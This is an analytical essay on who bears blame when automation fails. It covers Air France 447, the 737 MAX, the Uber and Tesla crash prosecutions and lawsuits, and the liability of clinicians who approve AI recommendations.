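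Elish accepts much of this, as well as automation's safety record, but replies that the pilots were "systemically disempowered" from using the information they had. Automation had done most of the flying, so they had little practice flying manually, a problem Bainbridge had described decades earlier. Then they had to take over at the worst moment. Elish argues that regulators, engineers and managers contradict themselves by regarding automation as safer than a human until something goes wrong, then expecting the human to be safer.

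The BEA's evidence supports her view that others could have foreseen this. The BEA found that crews had repeatedly failed to apply the procedure for lost airspeed in earlier incidents, and that the aviation industry had not noticed the pattern. It also cited an internal Air France safety report that described some long-haul pilots' flying skills as poor. State inspectors were unlikely to discover such weaknesses because they checked only about 80 of the airline's 350,000 flights a year.

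Pilots survived the same failure in those earlier incidents, so it is wrong to say that the crew of Flight 447 had no effective control. But poor responses were also common enough to predict. Like the Volvo drivers who looked at the obstacle and hit it, the Flight 447 pilots could have prevented the accident but worked in conditions that made failure likely. They deserve some blame, and so do the people who created those conditions.

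Automation is generally safe, which is a good reason to keep using it, but that doesn't settle who should answer for the accidents that still happen. Pilots also deserve part of the credit for this safety record, because they were on board to handle what the automation could not.

### How the rules leave the pilot responsible

Under the US federal regulation 14 CFR 91.3, the pilot in command is "directly responsible for" the operation of the aircraft and is the "final authority" on it. Elish observes that the wording has stayed the same for decades while automation has taken over more of the flying, and that American courts have consistently treated this authority as the basis for liability. The rule has a sensible purpose, since somebody on board must be able to make a decision without waiting for permission. But it gives the pilot nominal control of everything the aircraft does, regardless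 of how much effective control the design leaves them.

That regulation did not apply to Air France 447, a French flight over the Atlantic, but its crew shows how far formal authority can be from practical ability. The relief captain was the co-pilot in the right-hand seat, who was the less experienced of the two, and the captain had not stated this arrangement explicitly.

Certification adds to the problem because the argument that the aircraft was safe depended partly on a quick and correct human response. According to the BEA report, certification experts had classified the severity of losing airspeed information as "major" because they expected the crew to diagnose the failure quickly and set a safe nose angle and thrust. The BEA found that the accident did not bear out those assumptions. Elish's point that a bad handover doesn't count as a fault in the autopilot is weak evidence about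 an A330 because it rests on guidance for small aircraft rather than airliners.

An investigator who asks only which part failed to meet its specification will soon be left with the pilots, because almost everything else on the aircraft met its standard. The Pitot probes exceeded the certification requirements. The European regulator had studied earlier cases of icing and decided not to make airlines replace the probes. Air France had started replacing them voluntarily, and changed those on its first aircraft on 30 May, the day before Flight 447 took off. The autopilot disconnected because the airspeed readings were inconsistent, as its designers intended.

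In 1986, when the earlier A320 was about to become the first fly-by-wire airliner, an aviation expert told a Minneapolis newspaper that its computers would protect the passengers from "any dumb moves by the pilot". That was true in Normal Law, but the newspaper's readers would not have guessed that the protection could disappear in an emergency, when a pilot was most likely to need it.

### The French trials

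Air France and Airbus both stood trial in Paris for involuntary manslaughter. Prosecutors had to prove that each company was negligent and that its negligence caused the crash, as CNA's *Airbus, Air France found guilty of manslaughter over 2009 Atlantic crash* explains. Air France was accused of not training its pilots for iced-up probes despite knowing the risk, and Airbus of doing too little to warn airlines and their crews. Both companies denied criminal liability and blamed pilot error.

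In 2023 the court acquitted Air France and Airbus. It found that they had made mistakes but that nobody had proved the mistakes caused the crash. The prosecutors had asked the court to drop the charges, though they later appealed. An eight-week appeal trial followed in the autumn of 2025, and on 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted both companies. It held them "solely and entirely responsible" and fined each €225,000, the maximum, according to The Standard's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash*.

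The two courts disagreed mainly about causation. The presiding appeal judge, Sylvie Madec, said the lower court had ignored "the causal chain within which the pilots' actions occurred". In her view, the companies' negligence had helped cause the pilots' errors, so those errors could not excuse it. This is close to Elish's argument. If a court treats the last human mistake as breaking the causal chain, a company can escape criminal liability because its operators reacted badly to a situation it had failed to prepare them for.

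Both companies announced appeals against the conviction, as LatestLY's *Brazilian Grieving Father Still Seeks Justice After Airbus, Air France Guilty Verdict* reported, and Airbus said it would go to France's highest court. An appeal there would consider points of law rather than what happened in the cockpit.

As things stand, the courts no longer shield the maker of the aircraft, but the protection lasted almost seventeen years. The fines amount to a few minutes of either company's revenue, so the main penalty is the damage to their reputations. Elish was also writing about public perceptions, which had years to form before any court ruled. The judgment shows that a moral crumple zone can be temporary, at least where bereaved families are willing to fight for so many years.

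The appeal court's wording goes further than Elish does. If the companies are "solely and entirely" responsible, then the pilots, who died in the crash and could not be tried, bear no responsibility. The BEA's findings don't support shifting all the blame from the pilots to the companies. The French pilots' union was more careful when it welcomed the verdict, saying only that it would be unacceptable to place responsibility "solely on the pilots".

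It is too early to tell whether other manufacturers should expect the same treatment. On 28 September 2026 a Paris court fined the airline Swiftair €225,000 for involuntary manslaughter over a 2014 crash that killed 116 people, as France-Guyane's *Ouagadougou-Alger* (2026) reported. But Swiftair was the aircraft's owner, not its manufacturer. Convicting an airline can keep its pilots from taking all the blame without affecting the technology's reputation.

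### The Boeing 737 MAX

Blame moved from the pilots to the manufacturer much faster after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. The crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. On both flights, a new automatic system called MCAS reacted to a false sensor reading by repeatedly pushing the nose down. After the first crash, Boeing referred pilots to an existing emergency procedure, which implied that a competent crew could have handled the problem.

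The second crash made that explanation much less convincing. One crew may be unusually bad, but two crews at different airlines had lost the same new model to the same system within five months, and the aircraft was the obvious thing they had in common. Regulators around the world grounded the fleet.

What the pilots could have known also mattered. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) attributes the 737 MAX accidents to business pressure that led Boeing to suppress safety work on the new system. Boeing told regulators that the system's good record on a military tanker was enough evidence, but the MAX version differed in important ways that Boeing did not explain to pilots. It is hard to blame people for mishandling a system that its maker kept them from understanding. The pilots of Flight 447, by contrast, had a written procedure for losing their airspeed readings and did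 not use it.

The Therac-25 operator in Tyler cleared herself of blame when she and the hospital's physicist made the machine fail again. The Ethiopian crash, which killed 157 people, did much the same for the crew in the first 737 MAX crash. Air France and Airbus had evidence from earlier flights that had lost their airspeed readings and landed safely. The aviation industry encourages crews to report such incidents without fear of punishment, but the BEA found that the reports were often too imprecise to show what the flights had in common.

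## Who has answered for crashes of partly automated cars?

Pilots and plant operators train for years before they supervise automation, while most drivers get a few screens of instructions. When a partly automated car kills someone, prosecutors and juries have to decide how much to blame the person in the driver's seat. They have reached quite different answers, as four American cases show.

| Crash | What the automation did | What the human did | Charges and lawsuits | Outcome |
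|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe, Arizona, March 2018 (Uber test car) | Detected a pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but did not brake for her | Looked down for five of the last six seconds | Prosecutors charged the safety driver but not Uber | Guilty plea to endangerment, three years' probation; Uber settled with the family |
| Gardena, California, December 2019 (Tesla Autopilot) | Kept going at motorway speed through a red light | Kept a hand on the wheel but did not brake | Prosecutors charged the driver; the families sued him and Tesla | No-contest plea to manslaughter, two years' probation |
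| Key Largo, Florida, April 2019 (Tesla Autopilot) | Steered straight on where the road ended at a junction | Reached for a dropped phone with a foot on the accelerator | An injured man and a dead woman's estate sued Tesla | Jury put 67% of the fault on the driver and 33% on Tesla; Tesla has appealed |
| Katy, Texas, June 2026 (Tesla Full Self-Driving) | Began a turn, which the car did not complete | Held the accelerator down for about six seconds, according to vehicle data | Prosecutors charged the driver; the family sued him and Tesla | Undecided |

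### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a street-lit road in Tempe when a Volvo XC90 hit and killed her. Uber had modified the car to drive itself and was testing it with one safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and cameras. The sequence below follows its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

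| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 | Vasquez looks down towards the bottom of the centre console. |
| 5.6 | The radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle. |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The classification switches repeatedly between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle. |
| 1.2 | The software predicts a collision and suppresses braking for one second. |
| About 1 | Vasquez looks up. |
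| 0.2 | An alert sounds, and the software plans a gradual slowdown. |
| 0.02 | Vasquez starts to steer, which switches the automation off. |

The car was travelling at 39 mph (63 km/h) when it struck Herzberg. Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its safety drivers to watch for them.

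Uber had added the one-second suppression because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The driver received no alert during that second. Afterwards the car would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision entirely, not just to make it less severe. When the alert sounded, less than four metres of road remained.

Uber also disabled Volvo's emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, partly because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash. Its system avoided Herzberg in 17 of them and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and Volvo had an interest in the result. But the NTSB also concluded that disabling the system had removed a layer of protection.

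Vasquez still had a good chance to prevent the crash. The car was about 107 metres from Herzberg when its radar detected her, and nothing blocked the view. A driver who reacted in 2.72 seconds, the average in Zhang and colleagues' review, and then braked hard would have stopped in roughly 82 metres. The NTSB also concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce the impact.

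But Vasquez had looked down at the console for 34 per cent of the time that the car was moving on public roads. Records from a video service showed that her account was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using Uber's tablet, but its log showed no interaction near the time of the crash. Fox News (2023) reported that her lawyers later said instead that she had been looking at a messaging app for Uber employees while the programme played.

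Uber had made this kind of inattention more likely. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and Vasquez had completed it 73 times in autonomous mode. In autumn 2017 the company cut the number of operators per car from two to one, which let it put more cars on the road. It banned phones and pointed a camera at every driver. Managers seldom watched the recordings, yet they had caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule in less than a year. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had checked Vasquez's recordings before the crash, and Uber had given her a performance award. The division had no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan.

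The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It found that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and a lack of measures against their complacency. It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross where she did and Arizona's lax supervision of testing as contributing factors. Like the French investigators of Flight 447, the NTSB put the human error first and then explained at length why it was predictable.

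The criminal case dealt with only one of these causes. The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber, so it passed the decision to Polk, a neighbouring county's attorney (Polk, 2019). She found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" (quoted in the Phoenix New Times). According to Fortune (2019), she also said the police should investigate Vasquez further. Polk wrote her letter on the case in March 2019, eight months before the NTSB adopted its findings about Uber's safety culture.

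Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide on 15 September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in an Arizona law journal. On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Under the plea, the felony could still be reduced to a misdemeanour.

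The criminal outcome looks very much like a moral crumple zone. Vasquez was the only person convicted, although she had not chosen the suppressed braking, the disabled Volvo system or the single-operator shifts. She did have some control, however, since she could have watched the road. The crash also damaged the technology's reputation. Uber settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona testing programme, and the NTSB severely criticised the company.

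Uber also removed the suppression, kept Volvo's emergency braking on and put a second operator back in each vehicle. When it simulated the Tempe crash with software from September 2018, the car began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the pedestrian. So six months after the crash, Uber had software that would probably have prevented it even with an inattentive driver.

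### The Gardena prosecution

Uber's car was a prototype with a paid supervisor, whereas Tesla sold Autopilot, a level 2 system, to ordinary drivers. On 29 December 2019 a Tesla Model S using Autopilot came off the end of a freeway in Gardena, near Los Angeles. It ran a red light at 74 mph (119 km/h) and hit a Honda Civic, killing Gilberto Alcazar Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez. Autopilot at the time could keep a car in its lane and at a set speed, but it did not stop for traffic lights. Tesla still let drivers use it on roads with traffic lights.

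At a preliminary hearing, a Tesla engineer testified that the car's sensors had registered the driver's hand on the steering wheel. The data also showed that he had not braked in the six minutes before the crash. A hand on the wheel was Tesla's main evidence that a driver was paying attention. This evidence is weak, because holding the wheel made no difference to the crash rate on Volvo's test track.

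Los Angeles prosecutors charged the driver with two counts of vehicular manslaughter. The Associated Press called it the first US felony prosecution of a driver who was using a widely available driver-assistance system. He pleaded no contest, accepting conviction without admitting guilt. In 2023 a judge sentenced him to two years' probation and later ordered him to pay $23,000 in restitution. The victims' families sued both the driver and Tesla.

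The charging documents did not mention Autopilot. Prosecutors treated the crash like any other in which a driver speeds through a red light, with good legal reason, because a person using level 2 automation is still legally the driver. But a court that considers only the driver's conduct has no reason to ask why the system continued at motorway speed after the motorway had ended. Prosecutors did not charge Tesla, so that question was left to the civil courts.

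### Benavides v. Tesla

A civil jury did consider the system's design after an earlier crash on Key Largo. On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. His foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control and prevented it from braking for obstacles. At a junction where the road ended, the car went through a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph (100 km/h) and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the Tahoe, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

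McGee settled with Angulo and the Benavides family, who took Tesla to trial in a federal court in Miami. They argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for, done too little to make them watch the road, and encouraged them to trust it too much. McGee testified that he had expected the system to help him if he made a mistake. Tesla argued that McGee had caused the crash by pressing the accelerator while searching the floor for his phone, and that no car available in 2019 would have prevented it.

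In August 2025 the jury found that Autopilot had a defective design and that Tesla had failed to warn drivers adequately. It put 67 per cent of the fault on McGee and 33 per cent on Tesla. It valued the plaintiffs' losses at about $129 million and added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others. Tesla's bill was therefore:

- Compensatory damages: 0.33 × $129 million = about $42.6 million
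- Punitive damages: $200 million
- Total: about $242.6 million, usually reported as $243 million

The jury attributed the other $86.4 million of the losses to McGee, and Tesla does not have to pay his share. More than four-fifths of what Tesla owes is punitive damages, so its 33 per cent share of the blame understates how severely the jury judged the company. The verdict also shows that a manufacturer can still owe large damages when a jury blames the driver for most of a crash.

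McGee would have been in a much worse position if he had been the one injured and had sued Tesla. Benavides Leon and Angulo were bystanders, so his mistakes did not count against them. A driver's own share of the fault does reduce the driver's own claim, and how much depends on the state. Suppose a driver has $3 million of injuries and a jury divides the fault in the same way:

| Rule | What a driver 67% at fault recovers |
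|---|---|
| Pure comparative fault, as in California | 33% of $3 million, or $990,000 |
| Modified comparative fault, as in most states | Nothing, because the driver bears more than half the fault |
| Contributory negligence, as in a few states | Nothing, because any fault can defeat the claim |

Florida used the pure rule at the time of the crash, but in 2023 it switched to the modified rule for most negligence cases. Under the modified rule, a manufacturer can be one-third responsible for a supervising driver's injuries and pay nothing for them. A bystander hurt in the same crash could still collect the manufacturer's share. The manufacturer therefore pays least for injuries to drivers who misuse the system, even if it could foresee the misuse.

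#### The appeal

Tesla asked the trial judge, Beth Bloom, to throw out the verdict or order a new trial. She refused in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. Tesla argues that the driver's recklessness caused the collision and that the car had no defect (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The plaintiffs reply that the jury heard enough evidence to conclude that defects contributed to the crash and that Tesla had misled McGee about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*).

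Outside groups have backed both sides. The US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups warned in a filing that the verdict could discourage innovation (Kang, 2026, *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*). An association of manufacturers objected that the verdict would punish carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving (Kang, 2026, *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*). Plaintiffs' lawyers answered that the threat of damages gives companies a reason to make safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*).

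The manufacturers' objection is unconvincing because the driver's recklessness is connected to the product. A company that sells a system requiring constant supervision can expect some people to supervise it badly, and whether Tesla did enough about that depends on its design as well as its customers. Tesla's best argument is about causation. McGee's foot stopped the car from braking automatically, so the plaintiffs need to show that better monitoring or clearer warnings would have changed what he did before he reached for the phone.

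The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to cancel the verdict against Tesla or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to Ifeng Technology (2026), a Chinese news site relaying a report by Electrek. The limit would lower the $200 million punitive award only if the court based it on Tesla's $42.6 million share of the compensatory damages. The punitive award would then fall to about $128 million, and Tesla's total to about $170 million. Three times the full $129 million in compensatory damages is $387 million, well above the current award.

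The appeal was still undecided when Curley reported Tesla's latest filing on 9 November 2026. Depending on its grounds, a reversal could remove the clearest American example of a jury holding both the driver and the manufacturer responsible. If the court only reduced the punitive award, the jury's division of fault would stand.

### Katy: a driver who pressed the accelerator

On 19 June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house, killing 76-year-old Martha Avila. The driver, who had been delivering food, told investigators he had been using Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Tesla's more advanced level 2 system. The system can follow a route, make turns and stop at junctions. He told medical staff he had been changing the music and then "passed out".

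However, the NTSB's preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), found from vehicle data that the driver had engaged the system but then overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100 per cent. The car was doing more than 70 mph (113 km/h) in a 30 mph zone when it crashed.

Covering Katy News' *Tesla Driver Charged With Manslaughter After Fatal Crash Into Katy Home* describes prosecutors' more detailed account. They allege that the driver first pressed the accelerator as the car approached a stop sign, which took it through the junction. When the system signalled left and began to turn towards his next delivery, he pressed the accelerator again and the car went straight on. He then held the pedal down for about six seconds, and he did not touch the brake in the last minute. Inspectors found no stuck pedal or mechanical failure, and hospital tests found no sign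 of a seizure, stroke or heart attack. His phone contained searches such as "Tesla fsd too timid".

If this account is right, the driver had far more effective control than Vasquez or the Gardena driver. He could have stopped the acceleration by lifting his foot, and he didn't have to notice a silent failure within a few seconds. Too much trust in the automation doesn't explain his behaviour well, because the searches suggest that he found it too cautious. Blaming a human for a crash involving automation is sometimes correct, and the Katy crash may be such a case.

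The evidence leaves some doubt about his state of mind. Prosecutors charged him with manslaughter, which in Texas means causing a death recklessly. Drivers occasionally press the accelerator when they mean to brake, and then press harder because the car doesn't slow down. If he did this, he probably wasn't reckless. The earlier press at the stop sign and the gradual increase in pressure make this explanation less likely but don't rule it out. The searches show what he thought of the system in previous weeks, but they don't establish what he intended that evening.

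The car's behaviour also needs explaining. The investigator who wrote the complaint said that pressing the accelerator gives the driver control of the speed while Full Self-Driving continues to steer. But as the driver pressed harder, the steering wheel moved from a left turn to straight ahead. The published account doesn't make clear whether the driver moved the wheel, the speed made the turn impossible, or the software stopped making it. It is reasonable to ask whether a car that can follow a map should let anyone accelerate to 73 mph towards the end of a residential street. A manufacturer might answer that drivers must be able to override the software in an emergency.

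Reporters have sometimes gone further than the investigators. An Associated Press story in Fortune (2026) said the NTSB's findings suggested the software was not to blame. The NTSB has not determined a cause and says every aspect of the crash is still under investigation. Avila's family sued Tesla and the driver for negligence on 24 June. In mid-July the driver was still in jail, with a hearing scheduled for 10 August, according to Covering Katy News' *NTSB Confirms Tesla Driver Overrode Full Self-Driving Before Fatal Katy-Area Crash*.

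### What regulators found about Autopilot

Individual trials can make each crash look like one driver's failure. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, could look for patterns across hundreds of crashes. Since 2016, it has opened nearly 50 special investigations into Tesla crashes that may have involved driver assistance, in which about two dozen deaths were reported, according to Emirates 24|7's *US opens probe of fatal Tesla Model 3 crash into Texas home*.

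Its main investigation of Autopilot ended in April 2024. NHTSA had reviewed 956 reported crashes and set aside about half, because the data were inadequate, another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot turned out to be irrelevant. It sorted the remaining 467 into three groups:

- In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard.
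- In 145, the car left the road in slippery conditions.
- In 111, the car left the road after the driver had inadvertently switched off the automatic steering.

In 59 of the frontal crashes that NHTSA could examine closely, the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds, and in 19 of those for at least ten. Most drivers braked or steered too late or not at all. Although these crashes look like clear cases of driver error when taken one at a time, NHTSA concluded from the pattern that Autopilot's checks on driver attention were too weak for how much the system let drivers do, and that this had led to foreseeable misuse.

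The figures show that many drivers failed in similar ways, but not whether Autopilot makes driving more dangerous overall, because NHTSA selected crashes for investigation and did not compare them with the miles driven safely. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen the warnings and checks, although it disagreed with NHTSA's analysis. NHTSA opened another inquiry in 2024 into whether the recall had worked, partly because cars with the updated software were still crashing.

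NHTSA also thought that the name "Autopilot" could lead drivers to expect too much of the system. Marketing matters in dividing blame because a company can tell drivers in the manual that they must always pay attention while suggesting in its advertising that they need not. In December 2025 California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted a judge's ruling that Tesla's use of "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" had been deceptive. Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to the second name, and it later stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing.

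Tesla is also fighting a claim by buyers who say it made false promises about self-driving. It has asked an appeals court not to let them sue as a group, arguing that nothing proves they all saw the disputed statement on its website, according to Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class*. The same difficulty arises after a crash, because a misleading name may make more drivers inattentive without anyone being able to prove that it affected a particular driver.

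### Does Autopilot switch off to avoid blame?

In 2022 NHTSA examined 16 crashes in which Teslas had hit stationary emergency vehicles or other vehicles at the roadside, and found that Autopilot had given up control, on average, less than one second before impact. This finding gives a factual basis to the popular claim that Tesla designed Autopilot to switch itself off just before a crash so that the company could blame the driver.

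But NHTSA did not say that Tesla designed the system this way to avoid liability, and no public evidence shows that it did. The automation may switch off for more ordinary reasons. A driver who brakes or grabs the wheel at the last moment turns it off, as Vasquez did in Uber's car 0.02 seconds before impact. The system may also stop steering when it can no longer handle the situation, or when emergency braking takes over.

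Switching off one second before a crash would not hide it from NHTSA's or Tesla's statistics. Since 2021 NHTSA has required manufacturers to report serious crashes if a level 2 system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. Tesla's own safety figures include crashes in which Autopilot was active in the five seconds before impact.

The timing can also mislead people because a company could truthfully tell reporters that Autopilot was "not engaged at the moment of impact" when the car had been steering itself until a second earlier. No driver could do much in that second. It is more useful to ask what the automation was doing when the driver last had a realistic chance to act than whether it was on at impact.

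The Katy crash shows that describing the system as "on" or "off" can be too simple. Engadget's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (2026) says that pressing the accelerator "disabled" the system. The NTSB says only that the driver overrode it, and the criminal complaint describes a car whose speed and steering could be under separate control. A fair account of such a crash has to identify who or what controlled the speed and the steering at each second.

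### The maker holds the data

That account depends on data from the car, and often on the company that built it. Uber gave the NTSB the recordings from Tempe and a playback of what the sensors had detected. In Katy, police downloaded data from the Tesla with the driver's consent, but by then the company had already given its version. Three days after the crash, Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's work on self-driving, wrote on X that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down. His post came more than a week before prosecutors filed charges and more than three weeks before the NTSB's preliminary report.

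The NTSB's findings have so far supported Elluswamy's statement. But Tesla had an obvious interest in the answer, because it is a defendant in the family's lawsuit and a formal party to the NTSB's investigation. The driver had no comparable record with which to check or dispute the company's statement.

The Benavides plaintiffs had much more trouble getting data. According to the Washington Post, Tesla said for years that it did not have a key recording of the crash. An expert hired by the plaintiffs then recovered it from the car's computer, along with evidence that the car had sent a copy to Tesla's servers shortly after the collision. Tesla said it had made a mistake and had not hidden anything. The two cases show how much a driver or a bereaved family may depend for evidence on a company that could lose the lawsuit, but they are too few to show that Tesla generally publishes helpful data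 quickly and produces damaging data slowly.

Official investigations only partly solve this problem. Federal law bars NTSB reports as evidence in civil actions for damages, so plaintiffs usually need the underlying data and an expert who can interpret them. NHTSA found that the crashes Tesla learned about automatically were mostly ones that set off airbags or similar safety devices. Airbags deploy in only about 18 per cent of the crashes that American police record, so neither Tesla nor NHTSA knows exactly how many crashes have involved Autopilot.

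## What are professionals answerable for when they sign off on AI decisions?

Lack of time is a weaker excuse for people who approve an AI system's output than for people who monitor a moving machine. A driver may have only a few seconds to correct a car, but a doctor who receives a recommendation from software can often order another test or ask a colleague. People who approve AI output are more likely to lack information, have too many cases, or have an employer who expects them to agree.

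Approving an AI system's output is a duty that comes with the professional's job. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) proposes criteria for judging whether such a duty is appropriate. The duty should be clear, suit the context, be achievable with the person's abilities and support, and not conflict with their other duties. If the duty isn't achievable, the person who signs off has only nominal control.

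### Doctors as liability sinks

NHS England's guidance requires a healthcare professional to take the final decision when AI supports a patient's care, and warns that the clinician may be legally accountable for it. *Legal liability of physicians and new governance in the AI era* reports that Japan's health ministry took a similar position in 2018, when it classed AI as a tool and left final responsibility for the diagnosis with the physician.

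Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, apply Elish's idea to clinicians. A clinician becomes a liability sink by absorbing legal liability for a recommendation from other people's software, much as a heat sink draws unwanted heat away from a machine.

Their example is software that recommends starting a diabetic patient on insulin. The doctor can accept the recommendation or make her own decision. She has information that the software lacks, such as what the patient wants. But she may not know that the software is less accurate for some ethnic groups, and seeing its answer may make her doubt her own. She could decide first and then look at the recommendation, but that only helps if the two agree. If they disagree, she still has to choose without knowing how the software reached its answer.

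Lawton and colleagues expect patients to sue the doctor because the other options are harder. Under English law, a patient who claims that a product was defective must identify and prove the defect, which is expensive when the product is an opaque AI system. The main statute dates from 1987 and doesn't seem to cover software sold without hardware. A negligence claim against the doctor needs less evidence. The doctor's employer is also liable and can afford to pay, but the patient must still show that the doctor was at fault. The doctor could try to recover some of the money from the software company, unless the company's contract excludes this.

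NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims for the health service in England, also expects far more claims against NHS organisations than against developers. Its cover applies even when staff use AI in ways their employer hasn't approved, but excludes the cost of defending criminal charges of gross negligence. An NHS doctor is therefore more at risk of being found at fault and harming her career than of facing a large bill. Doctors in private practice, who arrange their own cover, have more money at stake.

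The software company may benefit from the doctor's role before anything goes wrong. Lawton and colleagues point out that a product sold as support for clinicians is cheaper and quicker to bring to market than one sold as a diagnostic tool. Fortune (2025) reported a case in which an AI tool's false diagnoses entered an NHS patient's record. The tool was classed as low-risk, and the rules for such tools required a clinician to review its output first. The patient's practice appears not to have corrected the errors. If a regulator accepts light checks on a product because a clinician will review its output, a careless or overworked reviewer removes much of the protection.

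### What has happened to doctors so far

Lawton and colleagues are making a prediction, and they don't name any clinician whom a court has held liable for following an AI recommendation. Lawton, head of clinical AI at an NHS trust, lists himself as "a potential liability sink" in the paper's declaration of interests. Some doctors expect the same. One physician interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* said that if a psychiatrist trusted the machine and the patient died by suicide, it would still be "the psychiatrist's fault".

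Medical Protection's *Closing the AI liability gap* (2026) warns that doctors could be held wholly liable, but its two examples are hypothetical. In one, a GP follows software that wrongly recommends more warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, and the patient has a serious bleed. In the other, AI finds nothing abnormal on a chest X-ray, and the reassured radiologist misses a cancer. Medical Protection defends doctors against claims, so it has an interest in developers sharing the liability. The radiologist in its example also had more control than the term "liability sink" suggests, because they could read the X-ray themselves and a later reviewer saw the abnormality. Jurors might be more sympathetic to a radiologist who had read the image twice, according to a study described in AJMC's *AI in Radiology* (2026).

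Regulators have started to receive complaints about clinicians' use of AI. The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, received eight about alleged inappropriate use in 2025 and six in the first half of 2026, according to Patient Safety Learning (2026), citing the Health Service Journal. It closed six of the 2025 complaints at the first stage and investigated two, one of which was still open. The nursing regulator received four referrals in 2025 and one in 2026. These numbers are small, and they don't show how many cases involved a plausible liability sink, meaning a doctor who relied on an approved system rather than one who pasted a patient's symptoms into a chatbot.

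Negligence claims take longer. NHS Resolution says no case law has yet clarified the standard of care for doctors using AI. It has received its first claims in which AI was a possible factor, according to a September 2026 opinion article cited in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on clinical reasoning. A claim is only an allegation, so it is not yet known whether British doctors are absorbing liability for AI in the way Lawton and colleagues fear.

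### A normal heart report in Alabama

American courts have decided more cases, though mostly about ordinary software. In *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, Mello and Guha (2024) reviewed 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries involving AI or other software, some outside healthcare. The claims were not always against doctors. In *Lowe v. Cerner*, the court upheld a claim that a drug-management program's defective interface made physicians believe they had scheduled medication when they hadn't.

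Mello and Guha found that patients struggle to sue developers unless they can identify a specific design defect. Patients may also struggle to sue doctors, so they could lose against both. A model can work well for most patients and badly for a few, which makes it hard to prove that a doctor should have known its output was unreliable for a particular person.

The case closest to Lawton and colleagues' argument is *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation*, which the Alabama Supreme Court decided in 2023. According to the opinion on FindLaw, Joshua Sampson, aged 29, went to a clinic for heart screening in August 2015 because his father had died of a congenital heart defect. Clinic staff tested him and sent the measurements to HeartWise in Texas, whose software marked each result as normal or abnormal. The report marked his heart ultrasound as normal. His mother said a nurse practitioner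 told him in September that he had a clean bill of health. On 5 October he collapsed and died of a different congenital heart condition.

His widow sued HeartWise, the clinic and the two doctors who owned it. The trial court ruled for all of them without a trial, but the Supreme Court partly reversed it. According to Mello and Guha, the ordinary negligence claim against HeartWise failed because its licence gave the doctors responsibility for the final decision and HeartWise wasn't a healthcare provider under state law. HLC's *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* also emphasises the licence. HeartWise had in effect used a contract to put the clinic between itself and the patient.

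According to the opinion, the negligence claim against the doctors survived for a procedural reason. The doctors had never asked the trial court to dismiss it, so the court had no authority to do so. The court didn't find that they had done anything wrong. Mello and Guha give a different reason, writing that the claim could proceed because the doctors had allegedly failed to scrutinise the software's output. The Supreme Court also revived a fraud claim against HeartWise over its advertising. HeartWise's brochure said its assessment "eliminates months of experimentation finding the right diagnosis", but its lawyers called the product "a screening program, not a diagnostic program".

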